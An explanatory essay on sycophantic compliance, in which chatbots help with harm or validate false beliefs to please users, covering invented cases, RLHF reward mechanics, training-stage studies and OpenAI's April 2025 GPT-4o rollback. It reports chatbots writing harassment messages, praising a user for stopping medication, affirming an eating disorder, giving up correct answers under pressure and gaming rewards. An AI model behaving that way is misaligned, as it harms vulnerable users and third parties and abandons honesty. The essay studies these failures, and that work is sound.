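# When a chatbot helps with harm in order to please: sycophantic compliance between misuse and misalignment

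## What sycophantic compliance is, in three cases

In AI research, sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, candour or the users' own interests. Chatbots acquire it largely from training that rewards replies people like. Much of the research concerns small failures, such as a chatbot dropping a correct answer when the user objects. Sycophantic compliance is a more serious failure, in which a chatbot carries out a harmful request because of this tendency when a less approval-seeking one would have declined. AI companies commonly separate harms caused by people misusing a system from harms caused by faults in the system itself, and sycophantic compliance could be placed in both categories.

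Three invented cases show the range of sycophantic compliance. In the harassment case, a man tells a chatbot that he wants to torment his former partner. He asks for messages that will frighten her and adds that a good assistant would take his side. The chatbot writes the messages.

In the self-harm case, a man in crisis tells a chatbot that he intends to hurt himself and asks it to help him do so. He writes that nobody else listens to him and begs it not to let him down as everyone else has, and the chatbot gives him the help he asked for.

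In the delusion case, a man believes a higher power has chosen him for a mission. He thinks his psychiatric medication is getting in the way, and he asks the chatbot to agree that he should stop taking it. The chatbot agrees and tells him that few people see so clearly.

The three men differ in what they intend and in how sound their judgement is. The harasser intends to harm a woman who is not in the conversation and cannot object, and nothing suggests that his judgement is impaired. The man in crisis intends to harm himself, but the crisis is distorting his judgement, and few people would call him a wrongdoer. The man with the mission intends no harm to anyone, and his illness has damaged the judgement he would need to notice that the chatbot is wrong.

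The chatbot behaves in nearly the same way in all three cases. Each user's message states the danger and contains an approval cue, meaning anything in a prompt that shows which answer the user hopes for. In each case, the model complies because its training rewarded compliance.

That last point is true of the three cases by stipulation, but it would need evidence in a real transcript. A model might give the same reply because its safety training never covered that wording, or because it didn't recognise the request as harmful. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) treats as a hypothesis the idea that a model knows a request is harmful but answers to please the user, which nobody can confirm without a separate measure of whether the model recognised the harm.

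We can partly check whether a model is complying with a harmful request to please the user by sending the request with and without the approval cue. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses a similar comparison for false claims, counting agreement as sycophantic only if the model gives the right answer when the prompt is neutral. Wang and colleagues did roughly this with 296 harmful requests, adding to each a line that invoked praise, trust, dependence or disappointment and urged the model to comply. They tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. After training on sycophantic replies, the refusal rate on the pressured requests fell by about 8 percentage points in the smallest model and 28 in the largest. The added lines mixed emotional appeals with plain instructions to comply, so approval-seeking may not account for the whole drop.

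### How developers build a chatbot

In pretraining, the developer trains a neural network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The network learns to write nearly every kind of text that people do, including threatening letters and conspiracy theories, but it does not consistently answer questions or refuse requests.

Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, and it turns the text predictor into something like an assistant. Even a small set can considerably change how a model responds. Wang and colleagues raised models' rate of excessive flattery and validation by fine-tuning them on only 1,000 sycophantic replies mixed with 1,000 ordinary examples of following instructions.

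Reinforcement learning from human feedback matters most for the three cases. People compare pairs of replies and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses many of these comparisons to train a separate preference model, which predicts the reply a person would choose. Training then uses this model's score as the reward, making high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score measures approval, which is an imperfect stand-in for truth or benefit, so the chatbot can learn to flatter without anyone instructing it to. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers define sycophancy in different ways but share a worry about this gap between approval and truth or benefit.

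Presumably nobody rewarded help with harassment either. More likely, people preferred replies that took their side about an essay or a quarrel, and the habit carried over to harassment. There is evidence for the preference. In experiments by Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues (2025), reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, participants rated sycophantic replies as better and were more inclined to come back for similar advice. The paper also found that eleven models affirmed users' actions 50 per cent more than humans did, including where the users mentioned manipulation or deception.

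The tendency has been hard to remove. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. In October 2026 the company was still adjusting GPT-6 for some ChatGPT users to reduce "overly flattering language", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of OpenAI's announcements.

Refusal training pushes the other way by teaching the model, also from examples, to decline harmful requests. No set of examples covers every wording, so a request like the harasser's leaves the model with conflicting training, some to please the user and some to refuse him.

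Developers also publish rules of conduct for their models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers all three cases. It says a model should refuse when the user indicates illicit intent, even if it would give the same information in another setting, because helping would be "an implicit endorsement of the illicit behavior". For example, a model may calculate the volume of a sphere one metre in radius for someone who merely asks about a spherical bomb of that size, but must not do so for someone who says he is building one. The same rule applies to the harasser, who has announced his purpose. The model must also not encourage or enable self-harm. When a user has delusions, it should affirm the user's emotional experience without affirming or escalating the ungrounded belief. OpenAI added the guidance on delusions and mania only in October 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

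The company rewrote the document in October 2026, reorganising its rules around five values, including harm minimisation, as announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice.

Rules of this kind describe the behaviour developers are aiming for. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that production models do not fully match the Model Spec and that training can accidentally teach behaviour inconsistent with it. The rules are still good evidence of developer intent, meaning what the developer wants the model to do, and all three chatbots have acted against that intent.

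### Carrying out a task and validating a belief

The chatbot performs a task for the user in the harassment and self-harm cases, but in the delusion case it only validates, meaning that it endorses a belief, a feeling or a plan. The harasser gets messages he did not have before, whereas the man with the mission could already stop his medication but gains the confidence to do it. According to Georgetown Law (2025), overly agreeable chatbots put users with mental health struggles at particular risk.

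A chatbot can refuse a task and still validate the user. It might decline to write the harasser's messages but tell him that his former partner deserves whatever she gets. An evaluator who checks only whether the chatbot wrote the messages would pass that reply. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, reports that 1,658 replies, or 18.78 per cent of the total, received a passing verdict while also scoring high for sycophancy.

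The reverse happens too. One reply that OpenAI's rules forbid declines to help with anything related to a bomb, then gives the requested volume anyway. A single reply can also do both kinds of damage. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has gone two nights without sleep, feels close to universal truths, and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow to "connect the final dots". The forbidden reply cheers him on and lists the flights.

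Validation is harder to detect than compliance because it looks like kindness. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) counts a reply as sycophantic only if three conditions hold. The user must give a cue, such as a stated belief or a leading question; the reply must shift towards that cue; and the shift must compromise what the paper calls epistemic integrity, for instance by leaving a doubtful premise unexamined or omitting a needed correction. Warmth, empathy and agreement are not enough by themselves.

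The delusion case meets all three. The man states his belief, and the chatbot adopts it without considering whether there is any mission. If the chatbot had written that he sounded frightened and exhausted and should speak to his doctor before changing anything, it would have acknowledged his feelings and passed the test. The test is usable but not yet precise. Three annotators applied it to 48 items, and their agreement on the final verdict was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They agreed least, at 0.46, on whether the user had given a cue at all.

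The harassment case fits this test less well. Frightening messages need not contain false statements, and the man has not asked anyone to confirm a belief. It seems strange to describe the chatbot's failure as omitting a correction. The difficulty arises because the concept of sycophancy narrowed. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) cites Cotra's 2021 description of sycophants as people who will do "whatever it takes to make you short-term happy" or follow the letter of an instruction regardless of long-term consequences. That describes the harasser's chatbot very well. The definition that later became popular, from Sharma and colleagues, concerns replies that match the user's beliefs in preference to the truth, and it does not cover this case. Sycophantic compliance therefore needs its own definition, based on whether a less approval-seeking model would have declined.

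### Misuse, misalignment or mistake

Harms like these could be labeled misuse, misalignment or mistakes. Misuse is a user's intentional use of an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. Misalignment is harm that an AI system causes against its developer's intent for reasons that lie in the model or its training. A mistake is harm that an AI system causes because it lacked facts about the situation. Published definitions are more exact, and they do not all set the same boundaries between the three.

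In these rough senses, the harassment case is misuse, because the man means harm, and also misalignment, because the model's training led it to help him. The self-harm case is hard to call misuse, and the delusion case is not misuse at all. None of the three is a mistake, since the users disclosed the danger. If the harasser had hidden his purpose and asked for menacing letters for a stage play, the model would not have known that he meant harm. Its help would then have been a mistake, though he would still have been misusing it.

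The label has practical consequences, because companies deal with each kind of harm through different people and tools. OpenAI writes usage policies for its customers and the Model Spec for its models. For misuse by users, it lists precautions outside the model, such as blocking particular requests and monitoring. If training teaches a model to break the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a "serious bug" and changes either the behaviour or the document. The harassment case calls for both responses, because the model would be just as obliging to the next user if the company only banned the man, and he could still try a different chatbot if it only retrained the model.

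Testing divides in a similar way. OpenAI lists truthfulness and sycophancy as one area of assessment and specific safety areas as another. A typical sycophancy test contains nothing dangerous. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) put 1,302 multiple-choice questions to 22 models, adding a confident claim from a supposed expert that a wrong option was correct. GPT-4 adopted the wrong option 80 per cent of the time and the newer GPT-5 only 4 per cent. (The paper also uses the phrase "sycophantic compliance", but in the much narrower sense of a model giving up a right answer for the user's wrong one.) GPT-5's score is reassuring about facts but does not show how it would answer the harasser. A typical refusal test has the opposite gap, because it uses plain harmful requests with no appeal for approval. When Wang and colleagues reduced sycophancy in their models, refusal of plain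 requests did not reliably improve, and the clearer gains came on requests with added pressure. A model could therefore do well on both standard tests and still fail in all three cases.

The classification also affects who is blamed. If the harassment case is misuse, the man is mainly responsible because he broke the company's terms of use. If it is misalignment, the focus shifts to what the company rewarded in training and whether it checked the result before release. The choice is starker for the man who stopped his medication, because if the company classified his conversation as misuse, it would be accusing someone who meant no harm and was the person hurt.

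## How training on human approval makes a model too agreeable

If the people who compare replies for a preference model favour agreeable ones even slightly, the chatbot can develop a strong habit of agreeing by the end of training. How strong the habit becomes depends on how the developer scores replies and how hard it trains the chatbot on those scores.

### From comparisons to scores

Crowd-workers usually make the comparisons, and the preference model must turn many such choices into a score for each reply. A common method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often people choose one reply over the other. If the scores are a and b, then

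probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If raters are evenly split between two replies, the replies should get equal scores. If 60 of 100 raters prefer an agreeable reply to a candid one, the agreeable reply should score about 0.4 higher, and if 73 prefer it, about 1 higher.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a mathematical analysis by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), shows that agreeable replies can win most comparisons and still score lower on average than candid ones. Suppose that people prefer the agreeable reply by 55 to 45 in nine comparisons, but reject it by 98 to 2 in a tenth, where the flattery is grotesque. The tenth result outweighs the other nine, so the candid replies score higher on average. A few very popular pieces of flattery could instead give agreeable replies the higher average.

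Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may find a supportive reply kinder even if she does not share the user's mistaken belief, or she may share that belief and choose the reply that confirms it. They conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes the prompt also rates the replies. A thumbs-up button in a chat window lets users rate replies to their own prompts, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that the company used such ratings in training.

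### Mixing several signals

A preference model is often only one of the signals that a developer uses. OpenAI, in *Expanding on sycophancy*, describes reinforcement learning with reward signals "from a variety of sources" and explains that their relative weighting shapes the model's behaviour. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is one signal's score for a reply, each w is the weight the developer gives that signal, and the weights add up to 1. Real mixtures may be more complicated, but this sum is enough to show how changing the weights can change which reply scores highest.

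In an invented example, a man shows a chatbot his plan to put his savings into a friend's restaurant, plainly hoping for approval. The chatbot could give a candid reply, pointing out that the plan leaves no money for rent, or an agreeable one, calling the plan bold and wishing him luck. A primary signal that measures quality scores the candid reply 1.0 and the agreeable one 0.2, while a signal built from user feedback scores them 0.3 and 0.9. If user feedback has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the candid reply scores 1.0 × (1 − w) + 0.3 × w overall and the agreeable reply scores 0.2 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w.

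| Weight on user feedback | Candid reply | Agreeable reply |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 57% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 70% | 0.51 | 0.69 |

The two totals are equal when w is about 57 per cent. Below that, the candid reply has the higher total, and above it the agreeable reply does, although each reply's score on each signal stays the same.

The threshold also differs between questions. If the flaw in the plan were harder to spot, the primary signal might score the replies 0.7 and 0.5, and the agreeable reply would score higher overall once user feedback had more than 25 per cent of the weight. A developer could therefore choose a mixture that works well on easy questions but rewards flattery on hard ones. Li and colleagues argue that existing training methods give little guidance on settling such conflicts between rapport and truthfulness.

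### How reinforcement learning amplifies a small gap

Reinforcement learning changes how often the chatbot gives each reply. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βR), where R is the reward and β sets how strongly training favours replies with higher rewards.

Suppose that before this stage the chatbot gives the agreeable reply to the restaurant plan 20 per cent of the time and the candid one 80 per cent. If user feedback has 60 per cent of the weight, the agreeable reply scores only 0.04 higher than the candid one. Training would then raise its share to 27 per cent if β is 10, 65 per cent if β is 50 and 93 per cent if β is 100. If user feedback had 50 per cent of the weight and β were 50, training would instead cut the agreeable reply's share to about 0.2 per cent.

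The effect also depends on how often the chatbot gave the agreeable reply before training. If it did so only once in a thousand times, a β of 50 would raise that share to less than 1 per cent, even with the reward tilted towards agreement. So a model that is already confident of the right answer has little sycophancy to amplify. Very strong training can also make a model more agreeable if a few agreeable replies have extremely high scores, even when candid replies score better on average.

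### The evidence that people and preference models favour agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave the first evidence of sycophancy across several commercial assistants. They tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2, all since superseded. The assistants praised an argument, poem or mathematical solution more when the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they often apologised for correct answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. A hesitant wrong suggestion from the user cut accuracy by up to 27 per cent. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants frequently repeated the error, though they could name the right poet if asked.

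To find out whether human preferences were partly responsible, the researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the better reply. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model then predicted people's choices from those features. It predicted 71.3 per cent of choices correctly on pairs it had not seen, about as many as a large preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, however, as no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies. A 56 to 44 split corresponds to a gap of only 0.24 in a preference model's scores, so the effect on a chatbot depends heavily on how strongly later training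 optimises for those scores.

Sharma and colleagues also examined the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 common misconceptions and compared replies that endorsed them with replies that corrected them. The preference model favoured the sycophantic reply over a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. The sycophantic replies had an advantage in this comparison, because each was the best-scoring of 4,096 attempts, while the corrections were short and gave no reasons. The preference model usually favoured corrections that included an explanation, but it still chose the sycophantic reply 45 per cent of the time for the misconceptions that Claude 2 rated most plausible. Crowd-workers without internet access also preferred the truthful reply less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

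Optimizing for the preference model's ratings had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some kinds grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but two kinds shrank when the preference model instead picked the best of up to 32 replies from another model. Its picks were always more sycophantic than the ones it made when a prompt asked for the truth. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so the preference model cannot have been its only source.

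Shapira and colleagues offer a likely explanation for the mixed results. They wrote prompts in which a user held a false belief, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user for each prompt, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several replies, increasing the number of candidates raised sycophancy on those prompts and lowered it on the others. Whether training on approval makes a model more sycophantic overall therefore depends partly on which prompts the developer trains it on.

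### Learning to agree from data that does not reward agreement

A surprising result comes from training data that did not favour agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies OLMo 3, a model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. The developers used direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate preference model and trains the chatbot directly on pairs of chosen and rejected replies. Instead of asking people to choose, they took many of the chosen replies from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, assuming the large model's replies would be better.

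The large model's replies were better than the tiny model's, but the large model was 22.5 times as likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure. OLMo 3 gave up correct answers in 12 per cent of challenges before this training stage and 32 per cent after it. When the researchers trained it only on the pairs from these two models, the rate was 35 per cent. When they swapped the labels so that the tiny model's replies counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent.

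The pairs do not obviously favour sycophancy. Agreement with the user was about equally rare in the chosen and rejected replies, at 5.9 and 6.4 per cent. When just one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6 per cent of the time. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not make the model less sycophantic. OLMo 3 apparently picked up the larger model's habit from differences too small to detect in any one example. Not every training recipe has this effect, since sycophancy fell slightly at the same stage in Tülu 3, another open model, whose developers drew replies from a wider range of models.

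### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation

These results support two accounts of what a sycophantic chatbot has learned. The first is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal objective in a way its designers did not intend. For example, OpenAI trained an agent to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and the agent circled a lagoon hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. On this account, the reward itself favoured flattery, and the chatbot learned to do what was rewarded.

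In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right on the training examples, but the system learns a different goal that fits them equally well. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right-hand end. A chatbot makes a similar error if it is rewarded for praising essays that deserve it, learns to take the user's side, and then helps a user harass someone. Such a habit may spread widely, and in some experiments it has extended to a model tampering with its own reward.

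A researcher can tell the two apart in a particular case by having the preference model score both the chatbot's bad reply and a good alternative, such as a refusal to write the harasser's messages. If the bad reply scores higher, the chatbot is gaming the specification. If the refusal scores higher and the chatbot still writes the messages, it has generalised badly from its training or the training was too weak to change it. The answer may vary with the subject. Claude 2's preference model learned helpfulness from human judgements and harmlessness from an AI's judgements, so it could plausibly favour flattery about a false belief but score a refusal above the harasser's messages.

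The tilts that Sharma and colleagues found in that preference model and Shapira and colleagues found in public reward models fit the description of specification gaming. Shapira and colleagues, however, reserve the phrase "specification failure" for rewards that are supposed to check correctness, such as a test of whether a program runs. A preference model is supposed to reproduce people's preferences, so if people like flattery, a model that rewards it is working as designed. The error is then the developer's decision to use approval as the objective.

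The OLMo 3 result is closer to misgeneralisation, because the chatbot became more sycophantic even though the data favoured replies that did not endorse false premises. Blank and colleagues call it "unintended generalization". The fit is imperfect, since the chatbot may have copied a habit without learning any goal. The distinction affects the choice of remedy. Correcting the reward should help with specification gaming, but if the reward was already right on the training prompts, the developer needs new prompts where taking the user's side does not help him.

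### Making a chatbot warm

Developers can also make a chatbot more sycophantic without collecting any ratings. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style while preserving the meaning and the facts. They fine-tuned five models, from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and tested them on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

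Before the fine-tuning, the models gave wrong answers 4 to 35 per cent of the time, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the probability of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the research gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models will answer that this is a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

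To test whether any fine-tuning would have lowered accuracy as much, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a blunt, neutral style. These "cold" models did about as well as the originals or better. Instructing a model to be warm, with no further training, also lowered accuracy, but the drop was smaller and less consistent.

Warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates on a standard test, AdvBench, which is evidence that a friendly tone alone doesn't make a model help with harm. But like the typical refusal test, AdvBench uses plain requests, so it doesn't show how the models respond to harmful requests from users who express sadness, which widened the accuracy gap between the models most.

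Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible causes. People often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings, so the conversations in a model's training data may link warmth with dishonesty. Human raters may also reward warmth over correctness. The experiment cannot separate the two causes because developers had already fine-tuned all five models. Any link between warmth and agreement could come from that fine-tuning or from the earlier training data.

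### How much comes from pretraining

Approval training may be less to blame for sycophancy if models already learn it from human writing. Early studies disagreed on whether they do. As Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large models agreed with users' stated opinions straight after pretraining, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of those tests on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or no sycophancy.

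Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, attribute most of this agreeableness to the later stages of training. They gave five pretrained models, and the chatbots built from them, questions containing misleading cues such as a user's wrong guess. The pretrained version of Llama switched from a right answer to the suggested wrong one 11 times, compared with about 5,950 times for the chatbot version. Three of the other four pairs showed a similar contrast. The exception was Alibaba's Qwen2.5, whose pretrained version switched more often than its chatbot. Alibaba had used earlier chatbots to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it, which may explain the difference. A model can switch from a right answer only if it gave one, so a pretrained model that answered fewer questions correctly would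 also have a lower count.

Yao and colleagues used a finer measure. A model abandons its answer only if the user's suggestion outweighs the model's initial preference for that answer. If a suggestion reduces two models' preference for the right answer by 2 units, a model that started with a preference of 3 units keeps its answer, while one that started with 1 unit switches, even though the suggestion influenced both equally. The researchers therefore measured the initial preference and the effect of the suggestion separately, in 13 versions of open models taken from different stages of training.

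Researchers found that two kinds of sycophancy have different origins. Deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining. Every pretrained model tested shifted towards an answer that the prompt attributed to someone, and shifted further if that person was a professor than if they were a stranger who was usually wrong. Later training mostly kept this ranking of sources. Some of the shift is hardly deference, because merely mentioning that B was an option had at least half the effect of a professor endorsing B.

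Models learn to give in to objections after pretraining. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their answers, and almost always kept the ones they held firmly. The released chatbots gave up more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6 and 52 per cent of their firmest. Tülu 3 gave in most after supervised fine-tuning, when it had only been trained to imitate example replies, and preference training then reduced the tendency. In OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. Training on approval is therefore one of several sources of this behaviour, and in some recipes it partly reverses it.

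Both studies used multiple-choice questions and mostly small models, so they provide little direct evidence about a long conversation with a man who wants to stop his medication. They do suggest that developers have some control over how easily a chatbot gives in. In the study by Yao and colleagues, most of the released chatbots dropped even their firmest answers when the user objected and named a different one. The chatbot version of Qwen2.5 dropped only about a quarter of its firmest answers, fewer than the pretrained model it came from did.

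## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is an unusually well-documented case of a company releasing a chatbot that its training had made too agreeable. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published a short explanation on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), on 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) later added details from the New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

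### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. It wrote in its release notes that it had improved the model's memory and its problem-solving in science and mathematics, and had made "subtle changes to the way it responds". Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), he also admitted that the model "glazes too much", meaning that it flatters people too much.

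Users began complaining immediately. Staff watched the feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation starts. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator extracted the old and new versions, and the software developer Simon Willison (2025) published a comparison. The old prompt included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

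An OpenAI model designer, Aidan McLaughlin, at first blamed the old system prompt for the flattery. OpenAI later said that the line in that prompt about the user's vibe had not caused it, and other observers told Willison that the line was much older than the update. The flattery came from training, so the new prompt was a stopgap that could reduce it but not remove its source.

On Monday 28 April OpenAI started restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back first, and paying users followed on Tuesday.

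The version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in the Times that it was a version from late March, which staff called GG. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had complained were too sycophantic, but OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, names a version from November 2024 as the one restored. The Times's account is more plausible, because OpenAI said it had returned to the previous version, and its release notes list the last update before April's on 27 March. Altman had also received puzzling emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. The April update therefore seems to have worsened a tendency GPT-4o already had.

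### What OpenAI changed in training

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, fresher data and improvements to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI often tests such changes separately before combining them in one model and evaluating the result, and each of these had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

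The restaurant example suggests how testing each change separately could miss the problem. One change might not weaken the primary signal's influence enough to alter which reply scores higher, even if several changes together would.

OpenAI published little that would let outsiders check this explanation. It did not say what the primary signal measured or how much weight each signal had, and it did not report retraining the model with one of the changes left out. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first account, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and the employees who spoke to the Times gave much the same reason. User feedback is therefore the main suspected cause, and the role of memory and fresher data remains unknown.

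### The checks before release

Offline evaluations, one of OpenAI's four main ways of finding a problem before release, are sets of test questions that staff can run without involving users. They covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the update did well on them, including the ones that tested behaviour. OpenAI later admitted that they weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.

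The only warning came from expert spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks". Experienced staff who know the Model Spec well talk to each new model and judge whether it behaves as it should. Some said the update "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

According to the Times, engineers built many candidate versions of the update, and the one OpenAI released was called HH internally. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If they are right, some staff had recognized the problem before the launch.

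Safety evaluations had the most power to stop a release, because some were blocking evaluations, which a model must pass before launch. But these were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". OpenAI also tested how its models answered questions about high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. It checked its most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to create biological weapons, and asked people inside and outside the company to try to provoke harmful behaviour from them.

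OpenAI did not publish the update's safety scores, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that HH was among the few candidates that scored highest on intelligence and safety. A model could pass such safety tests and still encourage the man with the mission, who is neither malicious nor asking about a drug.

The last check was an A/B test, in which a company gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. HH did best of the candidate versions. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily.

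The A/B test was unlikely to reveal flattery because it measured almost the same thing as the new reward signal. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattering people, the flattery would win approval in the test too. Releasing the most popular of several candidates selects for approval a second time, after training. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, called sycophancy "the inevitable result" of shaping a chatbot's personality with A/B tests, according to VentureBeat (2025), but that is too strong because a company can choose not to release the winning version.

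OpenAI considered withholding the update because some expert testers were uneasy about it, even though the evaluation results were good and test users liked it. It released the update because of the users' reactions, and later described this as "the wrong call". Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the evaluations and A/B tests over the experts' spot checks. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to trust the A/B test, because by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure of success at the company.

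None of OpenAI's deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, even though its Model Spec already instructed the model not to be sycophantic. The company had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not made that work part of the release process. Anthropic had developed a suitable test in 2022, and Georgetown Law points to two public datasets that OpenAI could have used.

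Georgetown Law also notes that OpenAI had reportedly cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing that April. The cuts may have made a mistake more likely, but there is no public evidence that they were why the test was missing.

Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asks in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what a sycophancy test would have shown if the company had run one. A bad score would not have stopped the launch automatically. To stop it, someone would have had to decide how much flattery was too much and give up a popular update. A few days after the launch, OpenAI went back to an earlier version, GG, and accepted its sycophancy for the sake of its other abilities.

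### What the model told users

The most worrying examples that users shared involved medication. One user wrote "I've stopped my meds and have undergone my own spiritual awakening journey", and CNN (2025) reported that ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." Gerken's BBC article, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, reported the case as a Reddit user's own experience. OpenAI declined to comment on the case.

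VentureBeat quotes a more extreme exchange, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and left home because their family was sending radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT praised the user for "taking control of your own life". The user was probably testing the model, since the account often criticises AI and VentureBeat calls the message an example prompt. The reply is still good evidence of how the model would have treated someone who was ill, because the message was the only information it had.

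Both users sought validation, as did most of the others whose screenshots spread that week. One claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster, and ChatGPT said this was not "wrong". Another proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" as a joke, and ChatGPT said the idea "has potential". A third asked in deliberately misspelled English for an estimate of their IQ, and ChatGPT put it at 130 to 145. ChatGPT also reportedly praised a user for being angry at someone who had asked for directions.

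One user, pretending to have an eating disorder, described embracing hunger pangs and dizziness and asked ChatGPT for affirmations to celebrate them. ChatGPT wrote several, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew", according to a Bloomberg report that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites. This resembles the self-harm case because the model wrote something to encourage the behaviour, as well as approving of it.

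Only one of these eight examples involved a plan to hurt other people. A user posted screenshots of a conversation that ended, in the user's words, in "an open endorsement for engaging in terrorism". That describes approval rather than practical help. The user published the exchange as a warning, which suggests that this was another test. Seven of the eight examples are about approval, one is about carrying out a task, and none clearly involves a user who meant harm.

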